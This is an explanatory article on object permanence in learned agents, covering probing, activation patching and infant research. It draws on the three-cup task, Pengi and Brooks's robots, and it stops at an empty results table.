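# Whether learned agents need explicit object representations to act competently, and how probes for object tracking can miss what guides their behaviour

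## Agents, hidden objects and probes

The three-cup task tests whether an agent can fetch something it can no longer see. The agent watches a ball drop behind one of three identical screens and must then go and get it. Psychologists have given versions of the task to infants, several species of primate and four species of parrot. Success seems to require object permanence, which means treating an object as still existing while one cannot perceive it. AI researchers have since used the task to test embodied agents, which are simulated or physical systems that receive observations from a body in an environment and choose that body's actions.

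*Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Voudouris, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the simulated version. Each screen closes off an area with its own ramp, which lets the agent in but not out, so the agent cannot correct a wrong choice. The screens are equally wide, so heading for the largest wall doesn't help. In a control version, the walls are transparent or missing, and the ball stays in view. An agent that fails the control probably has trouble with ramps or steering, regardless of its memory.

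Robot arms are tested on a similar tabletop task. In the shell game of *Memory, Benchmark & Robots* (2025), a red ball is visible for five time steps before three identical mugs cover it and two empty positions, and the arm must then touch, push or lift the mug hiding the ball. Physical robots can already play harder games. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) describes a robot that finds a cube under one of four cups shuffled by hand, using a program that tracks the cups. Anyone can read that program and look for the part that represents the hidden cube, but a trained neural network has no such part to inspect, only its activations, the numbers it computes while running.

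One question is whether an agent needs an internal record of the ball to fetch it. It might manage without one, for instance by keeping its body pointed at the screen where the ball vanished. A second question is whether a probe would find such a record if the network held one. A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a chosen property, such as the ball's position, from a network's activations.

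### What the agent sees, does and carries forward

The simulated task runs in the Animal-AI Environment, a virtual arena that Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2023) describe in *The Animal-AI Environment*. At each time step the agent receives an observation, usually a first-person camera image, and returns one of nine actions: stay put, move forwards or backwards, turn six degrees left or right, or move and turn at once. It also receives a reward, a number it is trained to maximise. Touching the ball raises the reward, and each time step lowers it by 1/T, where T is the maximum number of steps in an episode (one attempt at the task). The policy is the learned rule that turns what the agent has observed into its next action.

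The arena is partially observable, meaning that each observation shows only part of its state. The simulator always stores the ball's position, but the camera shows the ball only until it drops out of sight. In the cup task, the agent cannot move during the drop, and by the time it can move, the view ahead is the same whichever screen hides the ball.

This limits the success rate of any memoryless policy, π(aₜ | oₜ), which chooses its action from the present observation alone. If an agent with such a policy ends up behind the left, middle and right screens with probabilities q₁, q₂ and q₃, these probabilities are the same wherever the ball fell, because nothing in view depends on the ball. When the three positions are equally common, the success rate is (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)/3, which cannot exceed one third. A policy that depends on history, π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ), can do better because one of the earlier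 images shows the drop.

The ceiling on a memoryless policy's success holds only if nothing visible varies with the ball's position. *μVLA* (2026) reports a shell game in which memoryless policies pushed the correct mug in 83 to 90 percent of episodes, so something they could still see, perhaps the arm's position, must have indicated where the ball was.

Some well-known vision-language-action models, the robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, take in little or no history. *MIKASA-Robo-VLA* (Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues, 2026) lists how many frames they take in at a time: one for OpenVLA, two for Octo, six for RT-1 and 16 for RoboVLMs. The paper also tests a version of the model π0.5 with no history on seven tasks where the robot must choose among several equally likely candidates. It succeeded in 33 of 140 episodes, close to the roughly 35 expected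 from random guessing followed by flawless handling.

There are two common ways to give a network a past. A recurrent network carries a hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates at every step from the new observation and the old list:

hₜ = f(oₜ, hₜ₋₁)

If the ball's position affects a recurrent agent's choice ten steps after the drop, and nothing in view or in the agent's posture reveals that position, the agent's hidden state, h, must have carried the information. That makes h the natural place to look for a record of the ball.

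A transformer instead stores the activations it computed for earlier inputs and, at each new step, computes a weighted sum of them, an operation called attention. It doesn't have to carry a record of the ball's position from step to step, because it can go back to the frame of the drop when it has to choose a ramp. The store is finite, though, so once that frame is no longer in it, the agent can do no better than one without memory, unless later activations have already encoded the ball's position. Someone looking for a record of the ball therefore has more places to search, and the current step's activations may be the wrong place.

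### How a probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a recurrent agent's hidden state contains the ball's position ten steps after the drop. The researcher runs the agent through 900 episodes, 300 for each screen, and saves the hidden state at that step as a vector h of, say, 512 numbers. The simulator labels each episode with y, which is left, middle or right. The researcher trains the probe on 600 episodes, split evenly among the screens, and tests it on the other 300. The agent's weights stay fixed throughout.

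The most common choice is a linear probe, which uses only weighted sums of the activations:

p = softmax(Wh + b)

W is a table of weights with one row per screen and b is a set of three offsets, so Wh + b gives one score for each screen. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing it by the sum of all three exponentials. Scores of 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0 become 78.6, 17.5 and 3.9 percent. Training adjusts W and b to give the correct label as much probability as possible, usually by minimising the average of −log p, where p is the probability given to that label. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula with a general function g in place of softmax. When the property is a quantity, g returns the weighted sum unchanged. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) fits a probe of this kind, w·z + b, to activations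 z from π0.5.

With 512 numbers per episode and only 600 training episodes, a linear probe could almost certainly fit the training labels perfectly even if they were shuffled at random, so only its score on held-out episodes is evidence about the agent. Each episode should also go entirely into the training set or entirely into the test set, because neighbouring time steps are nearly identical and splitting an episode would put near-copies of the training data in the test set.

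Probes for a property with categories are usually scored by accuracy, the share of held-out cases they get right. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a standard review of the method, imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low, which cannot be judged without a comparison. With three equally common positions, chance is 33.3 percent, but if the ball fell on the left in half of the episodes, a probe that always predicted "left" would score 50 percent. Belinkov also describes a stricter comparison, training the same probe on a randomised version of the network. Random networks pass on much information about their inputs, so a probe can beat chance on a network that has learned nothing.

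For a quantity, such as the ball's distance from the left wall, researchers often report R² instead:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where ŷ is the probe's prediction and ȳ is the average of y. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always answering with the average. At 0.75, the probe's squared error is a quarter of what the average would give. On held-out data R² can fall below zero. The measure would suit probes like those in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), which predict each dimension of a robot's movement from its activations.

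Suppose the probe for the three cups gets 186 of the 300 held-out episodes right, or 62 percent. Guessing would get about 100 right, and rarely more than 116, so the hidden state contains some information about where the ball went. Suppose also that the probe is correct in 96 of 100 episodes when the ball was on the left, and in 45 of 100 for each of the other two positions. Then it can tell left from not-left but is close to guessing between middle and right. If the agent kept only that one distinction, a probe could still score up to 67 percent, by getting every left episode and half of the rest right. The overall score can't distinguish an agent with this one bit of information from an agent with a vague idea of where the ball is.

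The score also depends on how the researcher defines the property. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a claim is well defined only for a given model, layer, property and dataset. In one network trained on the board game Othello, linear probes for black and white pieces scored 62 to 75 percent, while probes for "mine" and "yours" scored 99 percent.

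### Present, decodable and used

A probe does not change the agent's behaviour, so it cannot show what the agent does with the information. Activation patching can show this by replacing some activations in one run with those from another and measuring how behaviour changes. In the three-cup task, the ball is on the left in one run and on the right in the other. Shortly after the drop, the researcher copies the hidden state from the left-ball run into the right-ball run. If the agent then climbs the left ramp, the copied state contained something that guides its choice. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) defines the effect as M(patched run) − M(unpatched run), where M is any measure of the output. If M is the probability of climbing the left ramp and it rises from 0.05 to 0.90, the effect is 0.85. One limit of patching is that the copied state may contain a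 plan to turn left and nothing about the ball.

With both tools, we can distinguish three claims that people often conflate when they say that an agent "knows" where the ball is.

Information about the ball's position is present if the activations vary with that position, so that some function, however complicated, could recover it better than guessing. This is a weak condition, because a transformer that still stores its activations for the frame of the drop will usually meet it, even if it never uses them again. The information is decodable if a stated probe recovers it from stated activations on held-out data. The agent uses the information if changing it in the activations causes the agent to act differently.

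Information must be present in the agent's activations if a probe can decode it or the agent uses it. But it can be present without being decodable or used. The activations may encode the ball's position in a form that weighted sums cannot recover, or in a form that no later computation uses. Whether a probe can decode the information also doesn't establish whether the agent uses it. Barez and colleagues therefore list two misuses of probing: treating high accuracy as proof that a model uses a property, and treating low accuracy as proof that the property is missing.

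Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found both kinds of mismatch between what probes can decode and what affects a network's answer. They trained an image transformer to count black squares and rectangles, then probed the activations for individual image patches and swapped them between images. In the last layers, probes read the total count from object patches with over 90 percent accuracy, yet swapping those activations did not change the network's answer. In the middle layers, the probes did much worse, but copying a single object's activations from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from one to two. The experiment used only one network and 20 pairs of images. The probes also had only 750 training images for 768 activations per patch, so some of the weak decoding may come from a shortage of data. That shortage would not explain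 the last-layer result, because the probes there were accurate.

The network in that experiment only counts shapes, but a similar gap appears in robot policies. In *STAGE*, Jin, Liang and Shen (2026) kept the camera image and the robot's state fixed and changed only the instruction, for example from "pick up the black bowl" to "pick up the ramekin". They counted OpenVLA's movement as changed if it shifted more than it had for 95 percent of rewordings that kept the same meaning. Of 600 target swaps, 6.8 percent passed this test, compared with about 5 percent expected from rewording alone. In a companion set that identified the target by its position relative to another object, 7.7 percent passed, although linear probes could recover the intended target from OpenVLA's activations. Jin and colleagues claim only that the target is decodable, and their preliminary patching experiments had little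 effect on the movements.

Evidence that an agent uses its memory can also come without a probe. The recurrent robot policies in *μVLA* carry 64 memory vectors from step to step. In one task, the robot sees a coloured cube, the cube disappears, and the robot must then pick out the matching cube from five. The best version succeeded in 94 percent of episodes. When the researchers replaced its memory with random noise before every step, success fell to 9 percent, about the same as for policies with no memory. The policy clearly uses its memory. But the noise erases everything in memory at once, so we can't tell from the drop whether the memory held the cube's colour, a representation of the cube as an object to find again, or some instruction about where to reach.

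## What counts as representing an object

Researchers disagree about what an object representation is, and whether a robot's memory of a cube counts as one depends on the definition. Rutar, Markelius and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Science-Inspired Evaluation of Core Capabilities for Object Understanding in AI*, compare three traditions. Gestalt psychologists study how perception divides a scene into units. Developmental psychologists study how infants expect those units to behave. Enactive researchers, who treat perception as skilled action, study what an agent can do with them. AI benchmarks mostly test these abilities one at a time, so a high score for dividing images into objects is little evidence that a system can use those objects.

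### Five things an agent might encode

It helps to split "representing the ball" into smaller pieces of information, because most tasks need only some of them.

| Information | A task that needs it | A task that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Presence: something is there | Deciding whether a closed box is worth opening | The three-cup task, where a ball always drops |
| Place | Choosing a ramp in the three-cup task | Deciding whether a closed box is worth opening |
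| Kind | Fetching a hidden spoon when there is a hidden fork too | Fetching the only thing under a cup |
| Individual | Giving two people back their own identical cans of Coke | Handing each of them any can |
| Persistence while unseen | Expecting a moving screen to stop against a box behind it | Picking up a ball from an open table |

Swapping two objects while they are out of sight can show whether infants have attached a word to a place or to a kind of object. *Nonverbal Action Interpretation Guides Novel Word Disambiguation in 12-Month-Olds* describes such a test. An adult points at one of two objects and names it, then both disappear briefly and return in each other's places. Infants who attached the word to something with a certain appearance should look for that object in its new place, while infants who attached it to a location should look at the wrong object.

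*Object Representation, Identity, and the Paradox of Early Permanence* (Meltzoff and Moore, 1998) uses the example of two Coke cans to distinguish two meanings of "the same". The cans may look exactly the same, but only one is the same can you were drinking from, and you can tell which only by following where each has been.

Meltzoff and Moore also separate persistence from memory. An infant might remember a toy without representing it as still there behind a screen. Infants of four or five months who watch a toy roll behind a screen will look ahead to the far edge, where it is about to come out. This is not enough to show object permanence, because extending the toy's visible path would lead them to look there too. A better test uses two screens with a gap between them. The toy disappears behind one and emerges from behind the other without crossing the gap, which is impossible for a single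 toy that existed all along.

### Four tests for an explicit representation

An explicit object representation is a separable internal variable that stands for one object, persists while the agent cannot perceive that object, and can guide more than one behaviour. This definition gives four tests.

The variable is separable if a researcher can change it without changing the rest of what the agent holds, for instance by moving the remembered ball from left to right while leaving the agent's memory of the walls intact. It is persistent if it remains after the ball goes out of view. It is available to several behaviours if the same change redirects the agent whether its task is to fetch the ball or avoid it. It is capable of being wrong if it keeps its old value after someone secretly moves the ball, and the agent acts on that value. This last criterion is reasonable because a variable that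 could never be wrong would have to follow the ball at every moment, which no agent can do when it cannot perceive the ball.

A thermostat is a poor example of something that represents an object. Its metal strip bends with the temperature of the room. The strip is a separate part, and a candle held under it will make it give a false reading of the room's temperature. But it tracks a temperature rather than an object, keeps no record of the earlier temperature once the air around it changes, and can only switch the heating on or off.

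An agent that keeps its gaze fixed on the left-hand screen comes closer to representing the ball. Its heading preserves the ball's position during the delay, and if someone moves the ball, the heading will lead the agent to the wrong place. But the agent also steers with its heading, so it can't turn to avoid an obstacle without losing its only record of the ball. It also can't use that record for anything except going forward.

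A stored coordinate can pass all four tests and still not meet the definition, because it may represent only a place. For example, two numbers in the hidden state might encode the spot where the ball disappeared. If a cup then slides across the table with the ball under it, the numbers will change with the cup's position if they track the ball, and stay the same if they encode only that spot.

Some architectures reserve separate vectors, called slots, for individual objects. A slot's label proves little by itself, even though slots look like the clearest case of object representation because the designer has separated the objects in advance. If a slot empties when its object goes out of sight, it isn't persistent, and if nothing in the policy depends on it, it isn't available to guide behaviour.

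### Pengi and the bee it is attacking

Several kinds of encoding are tied to objects but fail at least one of the four tests. One is deictic representation, which picks a thing out by its current role for the agent. *Pengi* (Agre and Chapman, 1987) presents a program built on this idea. The program carries out complex activity that looks planned, but it uses no explicit model of the world. *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life* (Agre, 1988) sets out the theory behind it.

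Pengi plays a video game called Pengo, in which a penguin and several bees move among ice cubes. The penguin and the bees can kill each other by kicking ice cubes, and the bees can also sting. A conventional program of the time would have given each bee a permanent name, such as BEE-34, and kept an up-to-date model of their positions. Pengi instead uses what Agre calls entities, such as the-bee-I-am-attacking. Whichever bee the penguin is attacking fills that role. If the penguin turns from BEE-34 to BEE-35, the same rules apply, because nothing in them distinguishes the two bees.

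This allows very simple machinery. The part of Pengi that selects actions is a network of logic gates with no memory, so its output depends only on its present input. The visual system has some memory, in markers that follow chosen items around the screen. In Pengi's best trick, the penguin kicks one ice cube so that it stops against another, in line with a bee, then moves behind it and kicks it at the bee. Pengi makes the second kick because a cube is now lined up with a bee, and would do the same if the cube had got there by accident, so the sequence doesn't require a two-step plan, although it looks like one. Agre reports that the program was slightly better at the game than he was and won from time to time.

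The-bee-I-am-attacking does well on two of the four tests, because a marker can move to another bee while everything else stays the same, and the same entity guides chasing, waiting and kicking. It does worse on persistence, because the whole board is always in view and Pengi never has to keep track of a bee it cannot see. Agre accepts that other activities will need a central system with memory. It is harder to say whether the entity can be wrong. If the marker slipped from one bee to another, the penguin would be attacking the other bee and would not be mistaken about which bee it was attacking.

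Agre's examples from everyday life suggest that people also encode things by role, and that this can cause mistakes. He once used his coffee mug to hold down a newspaper, then picked up the mug to take a sip, and the paper started to blow away. A friend of his used the office water cooler both to drink and to wet his dry nose. When the cooler moved, the friend went straight to the new place when thirsty, but for a couple of weeks kept going to the old place when his nose was dry. If both habits had shared an explicit representation of the cooler, it would have needed only one update. The test of whether a representation is available to several behaviours is meant to detect this kind of sharing.

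One objection is that Pengi could not keep track of a particular bee, such as an especially dangerous one. Agre replies that people can hardly do this either. Someone following one monster among many in a video game will probably lose it, and when one of several identical things matters, people mark it or put it somewhere special. He grants that expressing unique identity is sometimes useful, but treats it as something language does. His reply is convincing for identical bees but less so for a ball behind a screen, because the agent in the three-cup task cannot mark the ball or choose where it goes.

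### Affordances, object files and sensorimotor patterns

Agre links deictic representation to affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's term for the actions a thing makes possible. A handle, for example, affords grasping. Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, stress that affordances depend on the agent's body as well as its surroundings, so a staircase affords climbing to a robot with legs but not to most robots with wheels. An agent could therefore encode that something graspable lies ahead without encoding what the thing is or whether the agent has met it before, which may be enough to pick up a mug. In the three-cup task, however, all three ramps afford climbing equally well, so an agent that responded only to the affordances in view would do no better than chance.

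Object files come closer to explicit representations. Daniel Kahneman, Anne Treisman and Brian Gibbs proposed in 1992 that the visual system opens a file for an object and adds features to it as they become available. In their account, the file stays attached to the object because the object moves along a continuous path, even if its features change. In their experiments, people briefly saw letters inside two shapes. The letters vanished, the shapes moved, and a single letter appeared in one of them. People named it faster if it had previously been in that shape than if it had been in the other one. So an object file picks out an individual object and can survive a short interruption, but it is temporary, and people can keep only a few open at once.

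Meltzoff and Moore propose something similar for infants, who on their account first re-identify objects by place and path and only later by appearance.

A third proposal doesn't assume that the agent starts with any notion of an object. Laflaquière and Hemion (2016), in *Grounding object perception in a naive agent's sensorimotor experience*, define an object as a set of sensory states that the agent can reliably move between. If its camera is on the cap of a bottle, it can predict that moving the camera down will bring the label into view, wherever the bottle stands. In symbols, object k is

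Oₖ = {{sᵢ}, {Δmᵢⱼ}}, such that P(sᵢ, Δmᵢⱼ, sⱼ) ≥ α

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are sensory states, Δmᵢⱼ is the movement that should lead from one to the other, P is the probability that it does, and α is a high threshold.

They tried this in a simulated world of 150 cells in a row, each with a value from 1 to 10. The object was a fixed pattern of 40 cells, and the agent's sensor covered three cells at a time. While the scene stayed fixed, every transition was predictable, so the whole scene counted as one object. They then repeatedly moved the object to random positions. After 350 changes, a clustering method picked out seven sensory states whose transitions had held in every scene, and these belonged to the object.

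The network of transitions supports predictions about parts of the object that the sensor isn't on, which is a limited form of persistence. But it records a kind of object rather than a particular one. Two identical objects would produce the same network, and the definition specifies neither an object's present position nor which of the two the agent has found.

### Infants who look but do not reach

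Research on infants suggests that object permanence comes in degrees, and that whether researchers find it depends on what they measure. The four tests may obscure this by giving the impression that an agent either represents an object or doesn't.

Jean Piaget judged object permanence by whether an infant searched for a hidden object. Infants begin to retrieve fully hidden objects at around eight months, but even then they make the A-not-B error. An infant finds a toy at one place, A, then watches someone hide it at another, B, and still reaches to A. A habit of reaching can't be the whole explanation, because infants also make the error after only watching someone hide and reveal the toy at A. Some infants even look at B, the correct location, while reaching to A.

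Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, tested younger infants without requiring them to reach. Five-month-olds watched a screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. The researchers then placed a box behind the screen, which either stopped when it reached the box (the possible event) or swung on through the space the box occupied (the impossible event). The infants looked longer at the impossible event, as if they expected the box to still be there and to stop the screen. Baillargeon later reported similar results at three and a half months, more than four months before infants start to retrieve hidden objects.

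One explanation of this gap is that young infants know where the toy is but can't yet act on one thing to get another, for example by lifting a cloth to reach what is under it. *Rethinking Infant Knowledge* (Munakata, McClelland and colleagues, 1997) tested this with seven-month-olds trained to pull a towel to bring a distant toy within reach. The infants had to pull the towel in the same way whether the screen in front of the toy was transparent or opaque. With the transparent screen, they pulled the towel in an average of 5.1 times out of seven when there was a toy on it and 2.3 times when there wasn't. With the opaque screen, the averages were 3.2 and 2.5, so a hidden toy made little difference. The experiment included only 12 infants, and ten others dropped out because they never learned to pull the towel reliably. Still, the explanation cannot account for why infants who could pull the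 towel for a visible toy mostly failed to do so selectively for a hidden one.

Munakata and colleagues proposed that the memory of a hidden object grows stronger with experience, and that reaching requires a stronger memory than looking does. They built a small recurrent network to show how this could work. The network receives a simplified scene in which a barrier passes in front of a ball, and learns to predict what will be visible next. Two outputs draw on the same 15 memory units. One represents looking, on the assumption that infants look longer when a ball they expected fails to reappear. The other represents reaching and learns the same prediction task, but it starts later and learns at a tenth of the speed.

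Partway through training, the looking and reaching outputs show the same pattern as seven-month-olds. The looking output distinguishes a barrier with a ball behind it from one with nothing behind it, while the reaching output responds to a visible ball but hardly at all to a hidden one.

To isolate the memory of the ball, the researchers took the activations for a barrier hiding a ball and subtracted those for a barrier alone. The result became less like the pattern for a visible ball the longer the ball stayed hidden. It became more like that pattern as training went on, with no point at which the network switched from lacking object permanence to having it. When the researchers froze the connections from the memory to the reaching output midway through training, reaching still improved about as much as in a normal network, because the memory was getting stronger. When they froze the memory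 instead, reaching improved less and remained sensitive to the length of the delay.

The model shows that one memory can be enough for looking but not for reaching, though it doesn't show that infants work this way. Munakata and colleagues deliberately made the reaching output slow, and it never controls an arm. They also accept that separate memories for looking and reaching would fit the data. Their account also offers an explanation for why five-month-olds will reach for an object in the dark. In the light, a weak memory of the toy has to compete with the sight of a screen where the toy used to be, but in the dark nothing competes with it.

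Critics doubt that the looking studies reveal any expectation about the hidden object. Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, repeated the drawbridge experiment with 36 infants. Different groups first grew used to different events, then all the infants saw the full set, with and without the box. The researchers concluded that preferences for novelty and familiarity explained the looking times. Pätzold and Liszkowski (2020), in *Pupillometric VoE paradigm reveals that 18- but not 10-month-olds spontaneously represent occluded objects*, describe a later study by Sirois and Jackson. It reproduced the original result, but infants also looked longer at any 180-degree swing and at any event with a box. The impossible event has both, so the two preferences together could produce the original result.

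Pätzold and Liszkowski avoided this problem by comparing responses to identical pictures. In their videos, a toy either stops in a doorway or passes through it and leaves. The door closes for two seconds, then opens on an empty space. The pupils of 18-month-olds were larger when the toy should have been there than when it had already left, but 10-month-olds showed no such difference. Many infants search for hidden objects by hand by ten months, so this result can't mean that they have no memory of them. Pätzold and Liszkowski suggest that young infants may not form such memories automatically, and may need the event to matter to them.

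Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024) defend the looking studies in *The violation-of-expectation paradigm*. They argue that the perceptual explanations fail for the particular findings they examine, but accept that a longer look is not enough to establish an expectation until researchers have carefully considered the plausible alternatives. The dispute leaves the youngest ages uncertain, but the differences between measures remain, since reaching in the dark and reaching past a screen also produce different results, and neither relies on looking times.

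### Does a role count as a representation?

Agre regards deictic representation as the fundamental type of representation, and there are good reasons to call it representation. The-bee-I-am-attacking connects the program to one particular thing in the world, and several of the program's decisions depend on that connection. A definition that excluded it would also exclude much of how people deal with ordinary things, since hardly anyone keeps a permanent name for the cup they are drinking from. *Is love an abstract concept?* goes further and argues that the stable object is itself an abstraction, which people have to build from their dealings with things.

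People who resist the word "representation" often mean something stronger by it. Rafiee and Sutton describe the classical view of a representation as an internal stand-in that lets a system reason about its surroundings when they aren't present. They cite Pengi and Rodney Brooks's robots as evidence that competent behaviour doesn't need such stand-ins. The word can also be defined too broadly. If any state that ties an agent to a thing is a representation, then so is a fixed gaze, and perhaps the metal strip in a thermostat.

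*Grounding Perception* (Laflaquière, Hemion and colleagues, 2018) offers a possible dividing line between reacting and perceiving. On its account, an agent only reacts when it adjusts its actions directly to its input, and perceives its environment when predictions about the results of its actions guide its choices. Pengi falls in between, because most of its rules respond to the present scene, but it also predicts where a sliding ice cube will stop and uses that prediction.

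Whether competent agents need to represent objects depends on how we define "representation". If the definition includes roles, such as "the screen I should go behind", then almost any agent that reliably fetches the ball in the three-cup task represents it, because the agent has to remember which ramp to take through the delay. The answer is then yes, but it tells us very little about the agent. If a representation has to pass all four tests, the same agent succeeds without an explicit object representation, and it becomes an open question which tasks it would fail.

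The narrower use is more informative because it separates agents that would behave differently. If the task changed after the drop from fetching the ball to blocking its way out, an agent with a record of the ball could use it for the new task, while an agent that had kept only a ramp to climb might climb it anyway. The broader use still matters for probing because a network may encode things by role, as the Othello network did with "mine" and "yours". A researcher who probed only for properties that don't depend on role would underestimate what the network encodes.

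## How agents can succeed without representing the object

An agent that remembers only which screen to go behind can fetch the ball without explicitly representing it. Other strategies need even less. Some work only while the target is in view, and others rely on the agent's body, its surroundings or a rule of thumb once the target is out of sight.

### Acting on a target in view

Pak (2023), in *Sensorimotor Contingencies*, describes a strategy for catching a high ball without predicting where it will land. The fielder runs so that the ball appears to rise at a constant speed while its image grows at a constant rate. A fielder who keeps this up will end up where the ball comes down.

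School physics explains the part about constant speed. Ignore air resistance and the fielder's height, and suppose that the ball travels horizontally at speed v and stays in the air for T seconds. After t seconds its height is gt(T − t)/2, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and its horizontal distance from the landing point is v(T − t). For a fielder already standing at the landing point, the angle θ at which the ball appears above the horizon satisfies

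tan θ = [gt(T − t)/2] / [v(T − t)] = gt / 2v

The landing time cancels out, so tan θ grows at a steady rate for someone standing where the ball will land, but not for anyone elsewhere in line with its flight. The values below are for a ball that travels horizontally at 15 metres per second and lands 61 metres away after 4.1 seconds.

| Fielder's position | tan θ after 1 s | after 2 s | after 3 s |
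|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m too close to the batter | 0.42 | 0.96 | 2.56 |
| At the landing point | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| 10 m too far back | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.61 |

The fielder should run backwards if the rise speeds up and forwards if it slows down. The fielder never has to work out v, T or the landing point.

Honeybees steer in a similar way. Pak describes experiments in which Mandyam Srinivasan and colleagues had bees fly down a corridor with vertical markers on both walls. Changing the spacing of the markers changed how close the bees flew to each wall, even when the researchers adjusted the colours to keep overall contrast constant. Pak concludes that bees enter a hive by controlling how fast the edges of the opening expand in their view.

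This kind of steering fails when the agent loses sight of the target. A fielder can keep running in the same direction for a moment if the ball passes behind a post. But once a ball lies behind one of three screens, the agent has no angle to hold steady.

In *Intelligence Without Representation*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (1991) argued for doing without internal models. Many AI systems of the 1980s built a model of the world from sensor readings, used it to plan, and then acted. Brooks instead built robots from layers that run in parallel, each connecting perception directly to action and exchanging little with the others. One robot, Allen, had a layer that stopped it from hitting things, another that made it wander, and a third that sent it towards distant places detected by sonar. The robots operated unsupervised in ordinary offices, and Brooks concluded that it is better "to use the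 world as its own model". A robot that can look to see where a desk is has little reason to store the desk's position, which might be out of date by the time it is needed.

Brooks did not reject every kind of representation, although critics often thought he did. *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical review with the same title as his paper, quotes his later description of the objective model that traditional AI expected, with "individuated entities, tracked and identified over time". That is close to an explicit object representation, and it is the part of the traditional approach that his robots lacked.

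Telling objects apart looks more like thinking than avoiding a desk does. *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (Beer, 2003) studies a simulated agent that catches circles and avoids diamonds. The shapes fall towards the agent, which can only move left and right. Beer produced its small neural network with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the best-performing networks and makes varied copies of them. The agent sweeps from side to side beneath a falling shape before settling under it or moving away. These movements help it tell the two shapes apart, and Beer asks whether the network contains anything that deserves to be called a circle detector.

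The philosopher Andy Clark, a critic of the more sweeping claims against representation, admired Beer's work. In *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, he writes that Beer studied behaviour that seems, on the surface, to call for a more traditional explanation. But the agent's sensors respond to the shape while it decides, so its success is little evidence of what it would need if the shape disappeared before it decided.

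### Which problems are "representation-hungry"?

*Doing without representing?* (Clark and Toribio, 1994) had raised this difficulty nine years earlier. It argued that the successes of Brooks and others came from problems that suited their approach, and that other problems are "representation-hungry". In the first kind of representation-hungry problem, the agent must deal with something absent, imaginary or merely possible, so its present sensations can't guide it. In the second, it must treat alike things that share no simple physical feature, such as all the valuable items in a room. A hidden ball poses the first kind of problem, but Beer's shapes don't pose the second, because circles and diamonds differ in outline.

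Myin, Zahidi and Degenaar argue in *Perceptual presence enacted* that an organism can be sensitive to a pattern without containing a description of it, just as the solar system follows Newton's laws without representing them. An organism may also be attuned to something that isn't there, but they expect further interaction to correct the mistake. For example, an animal that goes for the reflection of a fly in a pond soon finds out that there is no fly.

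This is more convincing for the fly than for the three-cup task, where the agent can't correct a wrong choice. Clark and Toribio are right that, to do better than guessing, the agent needs something that depends on where the ball went and lasts until the agent chooses a ramp. But this something doesn't have to be a record of the ball or be inside the agent's network.

### Four ways to find something hidden

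An agent can keep its body pointed at the screen hiding the ball, then go forward when the time comes. In the Animal-AI Environment, agents turn in steps of six degrees, so they can face in 60 directions, far more than they need to distinguish three screens. If an agent does this, a probe trained to find the ball in its memory may fail.

The strategy fails if the agent has to turn away. It also fails if the agent can't move until the target is out of sight, which is one reason to hold agents still while the ball drops. Where that isn't possible, a researcher could turn the agent during the delay. An agent that relied only on its heading would then set off at the wrong angle, with an error about equal to the turn.

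An agent can also leave a mark in the environment. Suppose a robot arm sees a ball go under one of three mugs and nudges that mug out of line. A minute later, it can lift whichever mug is out of line, using only what its camera shows at that moment. This extends Brooks's advice, since the robot has stored in the world something it would otherwise have had to remember. The mark is useless if someone straightens the mugs, or if they were already crooked. The robot must also be able to reach the mugs before it needs the information. Learning the trick may be difficult, because a nudge earns no reward unless the robot later uses it.

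An agent can also go to where the target was last visible and search from there. It has to remember only that place and does not need to treat the target as still existing. The rule works in the three-cup task because the ball stays where it disappeared. It fails when the target moves after disappearing, for instance when a cup slides away with the ball under it.

An agent needs no memory to search behind the largest screen. This strategy works whenever only one screen is big enough to hide the ball, which is common in simple experiments. It fails when all the screens are the same size, or when the ball is in a hole and there are no screens.

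### Children, trained agents and an agent with no memory

Voudouris and colleagues chose tests on which the last two strategies would fail. They used 4,202 Animal-AI tasks, 1,830 of which hid the target and so tested object permanence. The others were controls with the target in view, or basic tasks such as climbing a ramp. Thirty children aged four to seven played 51 of the tasks, including 38 permanence tests.

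The researchers trained ten agents, using two learning methods on each of five sets of tasks. PPO adjusts a policy directly towards actions that earn reward. Dreamer-v3 also learns a world model, which predicts how the environment will change, and uses those predictions to learn what to do. For each method, agent 1 practised only the basic tasks, for 2 million steps. Agents 2 and 3 also practised some or all of the controls. Agents 4 and 5 also practised 300 permanence tests, and agent 5 trained the longest, for 10 million steps.

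For comparison, the researchers wrote an agent with no memory. It approaches a target in view, moves away from red "death zones", and goes round a wall if one is in front of it or if the agent has stopped moving. They also ran several agents that moved at random. They counted a score as robust evidence of object permanence only if it was higher than those of both the random agents and the memoryless agent.

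The permanence tests fall into three families. The cup family consists of versions of the three-cup task. In the grid family, the ball falls into one of 4, 8 or 12 holes in the floor, and the agent must drop into the same hole. In the control version, the holes are shallow enough for the ball to stay visible. The third family follows Cinzia Chiandetti and Giorgio Vallortigara's experiments on day-old chicks. The ball rolls from the centre of the arena to one side, where a wall hides it. Some arenas have a wall on each side, others only one. In some tasks the lights go out while the ball is still midway between the two sides, and the ball is out of sight when they come back on.

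The table gives the percentage of tasks passed, with the control score before the permanence score in each family.

| Agent | Cups: visible | Cups: hidden | Grid: visible | Grid: hidden | Chick: visible | Chick: hidden |
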